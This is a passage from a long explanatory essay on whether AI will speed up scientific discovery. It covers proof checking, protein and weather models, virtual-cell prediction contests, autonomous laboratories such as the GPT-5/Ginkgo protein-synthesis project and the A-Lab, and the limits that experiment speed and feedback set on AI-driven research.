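| Proving a theorem | Proof checker | Whether the theorem is interesting |
| Writing software | Tests, sometimes a proof | Cases that the tests miss |
| Designing a wing | Simulation | Errors in the simulation |
| Finding a catalyst or drug | Approximate predictions | Whether it works at all |

There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how much of science resembles mathematics. The share is small if you count whole fields (mathematics itself, theoretical computer science and parts of theoretical physics), but larger if you count tasks, because nearly every science needs software and calculations.

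It is still smaller than the share of desk research, since a computer can't automatically check much of what scientists do at their desks. For example, a computer could confirm that Robin's data-analysis code ran, but not whether its figure for ripasudil or the much lower human one was right, because someone had to judge which analysis was appropriate.

The results from mathematics are therefore strong evidence that AI can become excellent at theory and programming, but weaker evidence about how fast it will make discoveries in a laboratory. Thang Luong, who leads the work on Aletheia, calls mathematics "an accelerated testbed for the rest of science". That seems right for tools such as agents that divide up a long project, but biology has no equivalent of Lean, which lets a computer check a proof.

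### Good questions and long proofs

Even in mathematics, automatic checking can't teach a model which questions are worth asking, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is deep or pointless. People had already posed the problems behind all three of the famous results. Developers could train models on substitutes for importance, such as how often later papers cite a theorem, but these are much less reliable than a proof check. Alex Davies, who also works on mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

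Understanding the Riemann proof may take a long time. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Someone who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its main ideas to take years.

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student verifying a difficult handwritten proof. When he began to present the details, his advisor stopped him and asked for the intuition, and he "had nothing".

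Fortnow points out that readers can now ask AI about a step in a proof they don't follow. People can also simplify AI's proofs. Within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version of the proof. OpenAI now describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

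AI can build on a result before people have checked it. OpenAI's October release included a paper that takes a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and four other papers in the release cite it. Another paper, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two more new results that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Chains of results like these let AI move quickly, but an error in one paper can undermine everything that depends on it unless someone has checked the whole chain in Lean.

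## Training AI where the answer must be measured

A proof checker can score a mathematical argument in seconds, but no program can reliably work out what a new drug will do to a liver. Someone has to measure it. AI could still bring rapid discovery in such fields if at least one of these assumptions is true:

- Existing records already contain many answers that nobody has noticed.
- A sufficiently capable AI needs very little data.
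- Scientists can simulate the missing data or collect it quickly.

The rapid view doesn't depend on all of them. Amodei relies mostly on faster collection, because he expects AI to invent better tools for measuring cells. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI will find answers in old data and also learn much more from each new experiment. *AI 2027* relies on existing records more than the others do, since its superintelligence overtakes the experts in other fields largely by studying what they already know.

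The gradual view is right only if all three assumptions fail or hold only in a few fields. Kelly rejected all three for ageing. He thought that published research lacks the answer, that thinking can't supply it, and that nobody can speed up the processes in cells.

### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold is the best evidence that old records can hold unnoticed answers. Biologists have deposited protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. Working out a single structure, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, could take months or years. When Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version that became famous in 2020, the archive held about 170,000 structures.

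AlphaFold also draws on the amino acid sequences of related proteins from many species. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a matching mutation in the other, because the protein might otherwise stop working. Parts that change together are therefore likely to be close in the folded shape. Laboratories had collected most of these sequences for other purposes, and nobody could have worked out the shapes just by looking at them.

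The field also had a fair test, a contest called CASP that began in 1994. Laboratories hold back newly measured protein structures while teams try to predict them. Channing and Ghosh give CASP much of the credit for AlphaFold because the contest defined the problem clearly and scored every team the same way.

Weather forecasters had similar advantages. Stations, balloons, ships and satellites have recorded the atmosphere for decades, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts combines their observations with a physical model to produce a complete global record of the weather. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of that record. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. GraphCast was more accurate than the centre's leading physical forecast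 on about 90 percent of the measures Google DeepMind tested.

Forecasters also find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. But the record covers only past weather, and Channing and Ghosh list generalizing from the present climate to a future one among the problems AI models haven't solved.

*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) examines how typical such successes are, using 2,507 published comparisons between AI and older methods of analysis. AI was both better and cheaper to run in 38.3 percent of comparisons in Earth and space science, but in only 8.0 percent of those in the life sciences.

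This gap is weaker evidence about biology than it seems, because AI in the life sciences mostly competes with simple statistical methods that cost very little to run, so it can hardly be cheaper. If cost is ignored, AI beat statistical methods in 73 percent of the life-science comparisons, about the same share as in science as a whole.

### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists have also measured gene activity in hundreds of millions of single cells. But many of these measurements are of undisturbed cells, and drug developers want to know how cells respond when disturbed.

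Several teams trained large models on such collections, hoping the models would learn enough about cells to predict the effects of changing their genes. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five of these models, and two smaller ones, with deliberately simple methods.

One test used an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models learned from all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The simple method added the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale, so if raising gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and raising gene B triples it, the method predicts that raising both will increase it sixfold. All seven models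 made substantially larger errors than the simple method.

Adding up the separate effects of two genes can't predict surprises, where the genes together do something that those effects wouldn't suggest. The researchers found 5,035 surprises among roughly 124,000 possible ones. Predicting them would be a good reason to use a complicated model, but none of the models did this better than a method that always predicts no change.

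Another test used three datasets from two cell lines to measure how well the models predicted the effects of altering genes when their training data included no examples of those genes being altered. The models did not consistently beat a simple linear formula, or even a method that always predicts the average response.

The best method was a linear formula first trained on experiments that altered genes in a different cell line. Training on huge collections of data from ordinary cells helped only a little. So most of the useful information in the existing records was in the much smaller set of experiments where someone had changed a gene and measured the result.

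*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from the drug company Pfizer, also describes a simple method that beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* reports that plain averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. The question is still open, as the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* points to newer comparisons that use measures on which the large models do better.

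The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, runs a yearly contest on this problem. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams tried to predict how human embryonic stem cells respond when researchers turn down particular genes. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models still didn't consistently beat naive methods, and the winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. One team showed that simply exaggerating the predicted effects raised one of the scores.

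The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in six cell lines, for which they received only measurements of unaltered cells and a list of genes. A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average response for every gene, and a score of 1 meant doing as well as a repeat of the experiment.

Most teams scored near the bottom of this scale. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.071 on the public leaderboard. An early entry from Wang and Yuan's team, which just averaged the responses that laboratories had measured in related cell lines, scored 0.108 and beat 59 percent of the 1,458 teams.

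The winner, Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, did far better, scoring 0.4399 according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). According to its headline, the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. Illumina (2026) credits the result to its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large collection of measurements from cells with altered genes.

The best model now clearly beats the average response, even in unfamiliar cells, which is a real change from 2025. It is still less than halfway to matching a repeat experiment. The result also suggests that more measurements of the right kind help a great deal, but Illumina combined the atlas with a new algorithm, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the measurements.

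### "That Alien Message"

An AI that could learn from very little data wouldn't need a billion cells. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, explored this possibility in his 2008 short story "That Alien Message".

In the story, people stand for an AI, and the beings who send them a message stand for us. The people have an average IQ of 140. The message reaches them through flickering stars, as a series of pictures that arrive ten years apart. From the first few, they work out much of the physics of another universe, which has five dimensions. The senders live so slowly that they don't notice how much the people have understood. The people eventually get access to the senders' internet and have a stranger mix some proteins, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. All this takes three of the senders' days.

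Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence he had. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis".

In principle, a very small amount of data can settle a question, provided that it's the right data. A perfect yes-or-no measurement can rule out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, so about 30 such measurements could identify the right hypothesis among a billion. If each measurement ruled out only a quarter, it would take about 72.

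titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied that pictures of a falling apple are the wrong data. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a camera takes three frames a tenth of a second apart, and the apple has fallen 0, 5 and 20 centimetres. If t counts the tenths of a second, the rule "distance = 5t²" fits all three. So does

distance = 5t² + k × t × (t − 1) × (t − 2)

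for any number k, because the added part is zero in each of those frames. The rules disagree only about the next frame, where the apple will have fallen 45 centimetres if k is 0, 51 if k is 1 and 33 if k is −2. A fourth frame showing 45 centimetres would leave only k = 0, but someone could always write a longer rule that fits four frames and goes wrong at the fifth. Scientists usually get around this by preferring the simplest rule, and an AI could do the same.

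Knowing the rule doesn't explain why the apple falls. The explanations titotal lists include that a huge mass attracts it, that the ground pulls everything down with a constant force, and that the camera is on a spaceship that is speeding up. All of them predict 5t², so a million more frames of the same apple wouldn't help to choose between them. Measuring the pull at a different height would help, because the Earth's gravity is about 0.3 percent weaker 10 kilometres up, whereas a constant pull would be the same there.

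Newton's law of gravity says that masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side attract each other so weakly that they appear to fall straight down, which looks like evidence against the law. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force. To measure such a tiny attraction, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with heavy balls and shield it from the air. At the end of the post, titotal admits that the pictures of an apple and some grass that readers had been studying were computer graphics, made without any theory of gravity.

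The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky said an AI would think of general relativity, and titotal shows that the AI would have no good reason to believe the theory. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky imagines a world where people reach the theory only after many experiments and then insist that nobody could have found it with fewer. He has a point, since Einstein finished the theory four years before astronomers first saw starlight bend as it predicts. But Einstein built on more than two centuries of physics, including precise measurements of light and the planets.

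A few ordinary observations therefore seem not to be enough, but it is still plausible that a very capable AI would need far fewer experiments than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this weaker claim. An AI might immediately suggest the measurement at 10 kilometres, which people might take years to think of. Even titotal agrees that AI could work out the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same experimental results.

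### What scientists don't write down

AI can read nearly everything that scientists publish, but scientists leave a lot out, most obviously their failed experiments. If chemists try 1,000 recipes and publish only the 50 that work, a model trained on their papers has no failures to compare them with, so it can't learn what distinguishes the recipes that work from those that don't.

Laboratories often still have records of those failures in their notebooks. In 2016, chemists at Haverford College and their colleagues published a model they trained on old notebook records, including reactions that hadn't worked. Attempts to make new crystals succeeded 89 percent of the time under conditions the model recommended, compared with 78 percent under conditions experienced chemists chose.

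Practical skill is harder to recover, because people often can't explain what they know. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and even those people didn't always know which details mattered.

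This is a problem for the superintelligence in *AI 2027*. An AI that works with a laboratory has less of a problem, because it can ask people what they did, watch videos of them doing it, or learn from its own failures. An automated laboratory can also record every failed attempt.

Even data that scientists have shared may be hard to use. Channing and Ghosh describe research data scattered across archives in incompatible formats, partly because universities give researchers little credit for tidying it up. AI is well suited to this work. During the 2026 cell contest, Wang and colleagues gave their AI agents seven datasets, and the agents searched public archives and added six more.

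### Learning from slow and unreliable tests

Reinforcement learning has worked very well in mathematics because a computer can score an enormous number of attempts. The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) explains that this is hard to repeat in biology because feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy, and each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

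With sparse feedback, a model may have no successes to learn from. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 of a model's drug designs would work, but the laboratory can test only ten. The chance that at least one of the ten works is about 3 percent. If they all fail, the results give the training algorithm almost no information about which designs are better.

Delay makes it hard to tell which decision led to the result. A drug project involves hundreds of choices, such as which protein to target, which molecule to make and which animal to test it on. If the drug fails three years later, that result doesn't show which choice was wrong. By then, developers will probably have replaced the AI model.

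Noise can lead the algorithm to reward mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 molecules work and that a test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. It will pass 9 of the 10 that work, but also 99 of the 990 that don't, so only 9 of the 108 molecules that pass, or 8 percent, actually work. Testing those 108 again would raise the share to about 45 percent, and a third round would raise it to almost 90 percent, but every round takes time and money. Repeating the test also helps only if its errors are random, because a test that is consistently wrong about a molecule will give the same wrong answer again.

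Sometimes no suitable test exists yet. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes slow feedback from cases where nobody can yet see the value of a new idea. It notes that human science partly gets around the second problem because many researchers follow their curiosity, and the community finds out later which ideas were fruitful.

These difficulties apply mainly to training. An agent can also change its plan after reading a result, as a scientist would, and one informative result may be enough. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen molecule. A laboratory test showed that many also stuck to the wrong molecules. The agents found the cause in the raw data and switched to other kinds of structure, which restored the accuracy.

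Another way to cope with scarce feedback is to build a substitute for the real test that can be run more often. Wang and colleagues did this in the cell contest, which allowed only two official scores a day. Over 34 days, their agents ran 4,550 experiments on a homemade version of the scoring system and made only 47 official submissions. The first version overstated the official scores threefold and had a correlation with them of only 0.24. The agents used the official results to find out what was wrong with it, and a later version reached a correlation of 0.88.

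The team's official score rose from 0.104 to 0.234, and its final entry came 102nd of 807 in the last round. The work cost about $7,700 in total. That is a good result for people with little experience in the field, but it still took human help. The largest single gain came after a researcher noticed that one of the six parts of the score had been stuck at zero.

The contest was also much easier than ordinary biology in one respect, because Arc had already done the experiments. The agents waited hours for an official score, while a laboratory might have needed weeks or months to produce the underlying data.

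### Predicting which ideas will work

If existing knowledge contained most of the answers, a well-read AI should often be able to tell which ideas will work before anyone has tested them. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, created a test of this called CUSP. They took 4,760 scientific advances from between January 2024 and March 2026 and turned them into 17,429 questions. The results below are for advances that became public after each model's training data ended:

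| Question | Best of six models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches would succeed? | 79% right | 25% by guessing |
| Would a particular result appear by a given date? | 53% right | 57% by always answering no |
| How could researchers solve the problem? | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 for resembling the real solution |
| When would the result appear? | 0.50 out of 1 | 0.58 by always giving the average date |

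One set of questions was about strengthening the painkilling effect of opioids in mice without making the side effects worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose a plausible approach, but a different one worked. Researchers published the real result in December 2025. The model rated it unlikely to appear by then and, when asked for a date, gave November 2029.

The models seem much better at recognising a promising approach than at judging whether it will succeed. This fits the idea that AI can narrow down what to test but can't replace the test. But some of the figures are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5.4 got only about 50 percent of the yes-or-no questions right even for advances published before its training data ended, which suggests that the questions were hard for reasons that have little to do with predicting the future. For example, some were about slightly altered versions of real findings.

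All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, but Wu and colleagues included only advances that had happened by March 2026. A sensible forecaster would allow for a result taking many years or never arriving, and would therefore look too pessimistic on a list that contains only successes.

CUSP also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI. People got 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, against 52.5 percent for GPT-4o, and 67 percent of the multiple-choice questions, against 40 percent. But GPT-4o came out in 2024. GPT-5.4 did far better on multiple choice in the main test, and the best models of December 2026 are stronger still. CUSP is therefore weak evidence that people can predict discoveries better than current AI.

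The 79 percent figure is the most encouraging for the rapid view, because a laboratory that could usually pick the best of four approaches would waste much less time. In real research, though, laboratories don't start with a list that is sure to include the right answer.

### Simulating or collecting the missing data

Scientists often know the equations that govern a system but can't solve them. A computer would need about 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, to store a complete quantum description of 28 electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction. So physicists and chemists use approximations and compare them with measurements to find out how far to trust them. A model trained on simulated data can learn the approximation's errors along with the chemistry. A living cell is far more complicated than 28 electrons, and biologists don't yet know all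 of its parts or how they interact.

Much of the effort is therefore going into collecting more measured data. In October 2026, Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, announced commitments of $1.8 billion to produce open biological data for training AI (*Open data for predictive AI models of biology*, 2026). The US Department of Energy will put in more than $500 million over five years for measurement, modelling and computing, and Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs and Meta will together invest $300 million.

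Not all of this will pay for new experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, is contributing datasets that the government has already spent more than $500 million to create. Putting them into a common format could still be very useful, as the Protein Data Bank showed.

Other collections are already large. In 2025, the Arc Institute offered contestants data on gene activity in more than half a billion cells. Illumina's atlas covers more than 200 cell lines relevant to disease, according to AiSeek's *Illumina’s BioInsight AI Lab wins the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026).

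Whether a billion cells is a lot depends on the question. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. If a laboratory altered each gene separately in 200 cell lines, a billion cells would allow 250 cells for each combination of gene and cell line. That is about a quarter of what Arc measured per gene for its 2025 contest, so a billion cells is nearly enough for a complete survey of single genes.

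But many diseases involve several genes at once, and 20,000 genes can form about 200 million pairs. Testing them all in one cell line, at 250 cells per pair, would take 50 billion cells. That still leaves out groups of three or more genes, different doses of a drug, and how cells affect each other in a living body. Laboratories can measure only a small fraction of these combinations, so AI would have to predict the rest.

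## How many experiments can be run, and how fast

How quickly laboratories can supply the missing measurements depends on their experimental throughput, which is roughly three numbers multiplied together:

useful information per year = experiments per round × rounds per year × useful information per experiment

The number of rounds per year depends on the cycle time, the time from choosing an experiment to having a result that can guide the next one. The Robin project tested five drugs in its first round and ten in its second. Robots could have tested hundreds at a time, a faster laboratory could have run more rounds, and a better choice of drugs might have included ripasudil in the first five.

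The formula is a simplification because the three numbers affect each other. For example, a laboratory that tests 1,000 nearly identical molecules learns little from each one.

### Experiments in parallel

Physics and biology set no fixed limit on how many experiments can run at the same time, so robots can greatly increase the number. A plastic plate about the size of a hand has 384 small wells, each of which can hold a separate experiment, and robots can fill these plates all night. The main obstacle to running millions of experiments is the price of materials, equipment and space.

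The price of DNA, for example, limits how many AI-designed proteins biologists can test. To test one, they usually order DNA that encodes it, with three chemical letters for each of the protein's amino acids. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, put the price at about ten cents a letter in 2024, so a protein with 1,000 amino acids needs about $300 worth of DNA. An AI could design 10,000 such proteins, but the DNA to test them would cost about $3 million. The price fell about 200-fold after 2000 but stopped falling around 2020. McCarty thinks another hundredfold drop could be one of the best ways to speed up experiments.

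Animal experiments are harder to run in large numbers because they can't be miniaturized to fit in the wells of a laboratory plate. Malina, in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, says it is nearly impossible to complete a round of drug experiments on mice in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000.

### 36,000 recipes for one protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an AI model to a robotic laboratory and had it work on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria, extract the machinery that builds proteins, and mix it with DNA and chemicals. The goal was to make a standard test protein as cheaply as possible. The protein glows green, so a machine can easily measure how much was made.

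Good recipes are hard to find because the ingredients affect each other. Even ten ingredients at five possible concentrations each make almost 10 million recipes.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes and a program rejected any that the robots couldn't carry out. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory mixed each recipe in four wells, usually left the mixtures at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on what might explain them and proposed the next batch.

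The project tested 36,000 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27 percent more protein per litre. The $698 figure comes from another team's paper, so this was not a side-by-side comparison.

It is unclear how much credit GPT-5 deserves. Between the third and fourth rounds, the researchers improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The results then jumped, but nobody can tell which change was responsible. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also warns against giving AI all the credit. Still, GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients behind the previous record before it saw the paper on that record, and only 2 of the 480 plates it designed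 for the six rounds had serious mistakes.

The recipes may not work as well for other proteins. When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine, but only six were plentiful enough to show up in a standard laboratory test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one production system.

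The choice of problem also made the large number of tests affordable. All 36,000 recipes were for the same protein, so the researchers could order its DNA in bulk. If each test had needed a different $300 piece of DNA, the DNA would have cost almost $11 million.

### What takes up the time

The reaction took about 20 hours, but the last three rounds took two months, or roughly 20 days each. The reaction therefore took up about 4 percent of each round. The rest of the work included running up to 128 plates, preparing ingredients and retesting some of the best recipes by hand. If the laboratory could have done all of that instantly, each round would have been about 24 times as fast, with no change to the chemistry.

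Most experiments have some waiting time that automation can't remove as long as the method stays the same. This table shows how many rounds would fit into a decade if each one started as soon as the last one ended:

| Experiment | Time for one round | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-free protein synthesis | About 20 hours | About 4,400 |
| Putting a new piece of DNA into cells | Up to a week | About 520 or more |
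| Testing a drug in mice | Two to four weeks | 130 to 260 |
| Following mice into old age | Two to three years | 3 to 5 |
| Following Alzheimer's disease as it develops | Several decades | Less than one |

A decade allows far more rounds of the first three kinds of experiment than most projects ever use, so much of the delay must come from what happens between experiments. AI and robots can shorten that delay, which supports the rapid view. For ageing and Alzheimer's disease, the gradual view looks right unless scientists find a quicker experiment that answers the same question.

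Some of the waiting times in the table could also be shortened. Biologists often grow DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. One cell needs about 30 divisions to become a billion, which takes ten hours. McCarty suggests using *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes and would take less than five hours. Biologists could also try to make *E. coli* divide faster by removing parts of its genome, so that each cell has less DNA to copy. Human cells divide only about once a day, so 30 divisions would take a month.

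A culture that is ready five hours sooner overnight doesn't help a laboratory whose staff go home in the evening, because a slower culture would also be ready by morning. It helps much more in an automated laboratory, where robots can start the next step at 2 a.m. Faster-growing cultures and automation therefore speed up experiments more together than separately.

McCarty also wants improvements to methods that nearly every biologist uses. The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, so making a common step such as copying DNA 10 percent faster could save millions of hours a year. He thinks these problems can be solved without AI, though AI would probably help solve them sooner.

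Malina, who works on machine learning at a gene-therapy company, thinks biologists put up with delays that have little to do with biology. A price quote from a company that runs experiments for others can take days, and locating a sample may take several emails. He contrasts this with a company that sequences a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, overnight for $15. He suggests publicly ranking such companies by speed and reliability, and holding contests to carry out standard procedures as fast as possible.

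These proposals are plausible because similar improvements have happened before. Over the past 15 years, for instance, biologists have replaced slow ways of joining pieces of DNA with one-step methods. But a project that saves two days on preparing DNA may still have to wait months for its mice, and neither McCarty nor Malina estimates how much faster research as a whole would go.

### Speed and reliability at the A-Lab

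Materials research avoids some of these delays because powders don't have to grow. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays. For battery materials, they also measure how well ions move through the sample. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments.

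Sisson reports that the laboratory goes through this cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still decide what to look for and deal with accidents. If a rack jams or a sample spills at night and the robots can't recover, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, using the laboratory's cameras.

In 2023, the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days, without human help. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. Such claims are hard to check partly because X-rays don't show directly what a powder is. Software has to compare the powder's X-ray pattern with those expected from different crystals, and similar crystals can produce similar patterns.

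This affects how much the hundredfold speedup helps. Suppose robots make 50 materials a week but experts have time to confirm only five. If the robots made 500, the experts would still confirm only five, although they might have better ones to choose from. Better measurements, more reliable software, or AI that could do the experts' checking would help. The correction to the 2023 paper is a good reason to count confirmed materials instead of completed runs, although it doesn't show what today's A-Lab can do.

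### Why robots do only a few kinds of experiment

Most automated laboratories are built around one kind of experiment or a few similar ones. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that laboratories can automate "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder.

Part of the reason is the time it takes to set everything up. If engineers need 300 hours to connect and program the instruments for one type of experiment, and automation then saves three hours per run, the laboratory has to run the experiment 100 times to recover the setup time. That suits a project like OpenAI and Ginkgo's, which repeated the same steps thousands of times, but not a biologist who does an experiment five times, sees something odd and changes the method.

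The instruments often can't communicate with each other either. In the A-Lab's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

Robots also work best when the goal is to improve a number, such as the cost of a gram of protein. Malina gives the example of directed evolution, in which biologists make many mutated versions of a protein, keep the best ones and mutate those again. A robotic system called PRANCE can do this with little human help. But researchers can't use the method when they don't yet know what they are looking for or have no way to measure it.

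The protein project also needed people for troubleshooting. In the first round, results from wells with identical recipes often varied by more than 40 percent. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, but Ginkgo's staff had to test the ingredients by hand and change some that were forming solids or were hard for the robots to dispense accurately. Typical variation fell to 17 percent. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' instructions, while GPT-5 chose only what went into the wells.

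Some faults are much harder to find. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse and once spent six months on a failing project at London's Francis Crick Institute. The cause was a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. Rodriques says a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily residue that shouldn't be there. A human scientist can do that without having planned to look for it, although in this case it still took months.

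AI may soon shorten set-up. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduces a common way for AI agents to operate microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments. The company says connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months and that its standard cuts this to hours or minutes. In the earlier example, if set-up took three hours instead of 300, automation would make up for the set-up time after one run.

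At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent used the standard to coordinate instruments spread across three incompatible computers. According to R&D World, Anthropic said this helped researchers work about three times as fast when measuring how cells or molecules respond to different doses. The gain is useful but far below the hundredfold figure for the A-Lab. The standard also works only with devices that a computer can control, which leaves out much of what people do at a laboratory bench.

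### AI companies open laboratories

Some AI companies now have their own laboratories. Google DeepMind has set up one for biology inside the Francis Crick Institute and is investing in automated laboratories. It also gives independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money to test its ideas. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) revealed in September that Anthropic has set up a biology laboratory too. The company says it wants to find treatments for rare diseases.

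OpenAI used Ginkgo's robots instead of building its own, and it plans to apply the same kind of loop to other biological experiments. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories.

These companies can use as much AI as anyone, so their interest in laboratories suggests they don't expect thinking to replace experiments soon. They behave as if the elasticity of substitution between the two is fairly low. But they may have other motives, such as collecting data their competitors don't have.

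### Fewer experiments through better choices

In principle, a clever plan can save many experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds blocks a harmful enzyme. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. A laboratory could instead number the compounds from 0 to 999 and write each number as ten binary digits. It would put every compound whose first digit is 1 in the first well, every compound whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. If the enzyme is blocked in a well, the corresponding digit of the right compound's number is 1, and if not, it is 0. The laboratory could therefore identify the compound with ten wells, all tested at once.

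In practice, hundreds of compounds in one well might react with each other, and if two of them blocked the enzyme, the ten digits could wrongly identify a third. Laboratories that mix compounds therefore use smaller groups and do extra tests, so they save less.

In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026), two Claude models designed proteins to stick to 15 targets, an early step in developing some drugs, and succeeded with 14. Depending on the set-up, 22 to 35 percent of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic considers typical. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about three to five designs on average to get one success, instead of seven to ten.

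The comparison is rough, because a typical success rate comes from projects with different targets. It is also a better guide to cost than to time. A laboratory can test ten designs on one plate in the same time as three, so better designs save months only if they let the project skip a whole round.

The evidence from the protein-recipe project is less encouraging. In the first three rounds, a language model acting as a senior scientist graded GPT-5's plans, and the grades helped determine which ones the laboratory carried out. Some of the best recipes came from plans with high grades and others from plans with low grades. Over the next two rounds, the researchers picked at random from the plans that passed the automatic check, and the results still improved. Smith and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether the grades were useful. GPT-5's plans may have been too similar in quality for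 the grades to matter.

Even a well-chosen experiment may be a poor guide to what researchers want to know. The robots did most of their tests in tiny wells, but the record-low cost of $422 came from larger tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. Of Smith and colleagues' six top recipes, the cheapest in tubes produced the least protein in the 384-well plates, so researchers using only the plates would have ranked it last. The plates produced far more results, but each tube result was better evidence of how a recipe would perform in tubes.

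### Two tests of Co-Scientist

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is designed to help scientists choose what to test. When Gary Peltz used it to look for drugs against liver scarring, two of the three drugs it suggested worked in human liver cells, while neither of the two he chose himself did. Both successful drugs also helped the cells regenerate.

The result shows that an AI can find promising drugs that an expert didn't choose, but its lead over Peltz could be luck. If two of the five drugs were going to work and Co-Scientist had picked its three at random, it would have picked both of them 30 percent of the time. A convincing comparison would need dozens of drugs and several experts.

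The test also shows how much a good choice of drugs can help a small laboratory. Co-Scientist's three drugs gave Peltz two leads after one round. If he had tested only his own two, he would have had nothing to follow up and would have had to start again with new candidates.

José Penadés's superbug problem was a harder test because Co-Scientist had to explain how the bacteria spread resistance, not pick from existing drugs. Its preferred explanation, which matched his team's unpublished one, was that some superbugs use tails taken from viruses to get into new host species. Surprised, Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had accessed his computer, and Google confirmed that it hadn't.

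The ranking was valuable as well as the idea. A laboratory that tested the five explanations in random order would need to test three, on average, to reach the right one, but only one if it started at the top of Co-Scientist's list.

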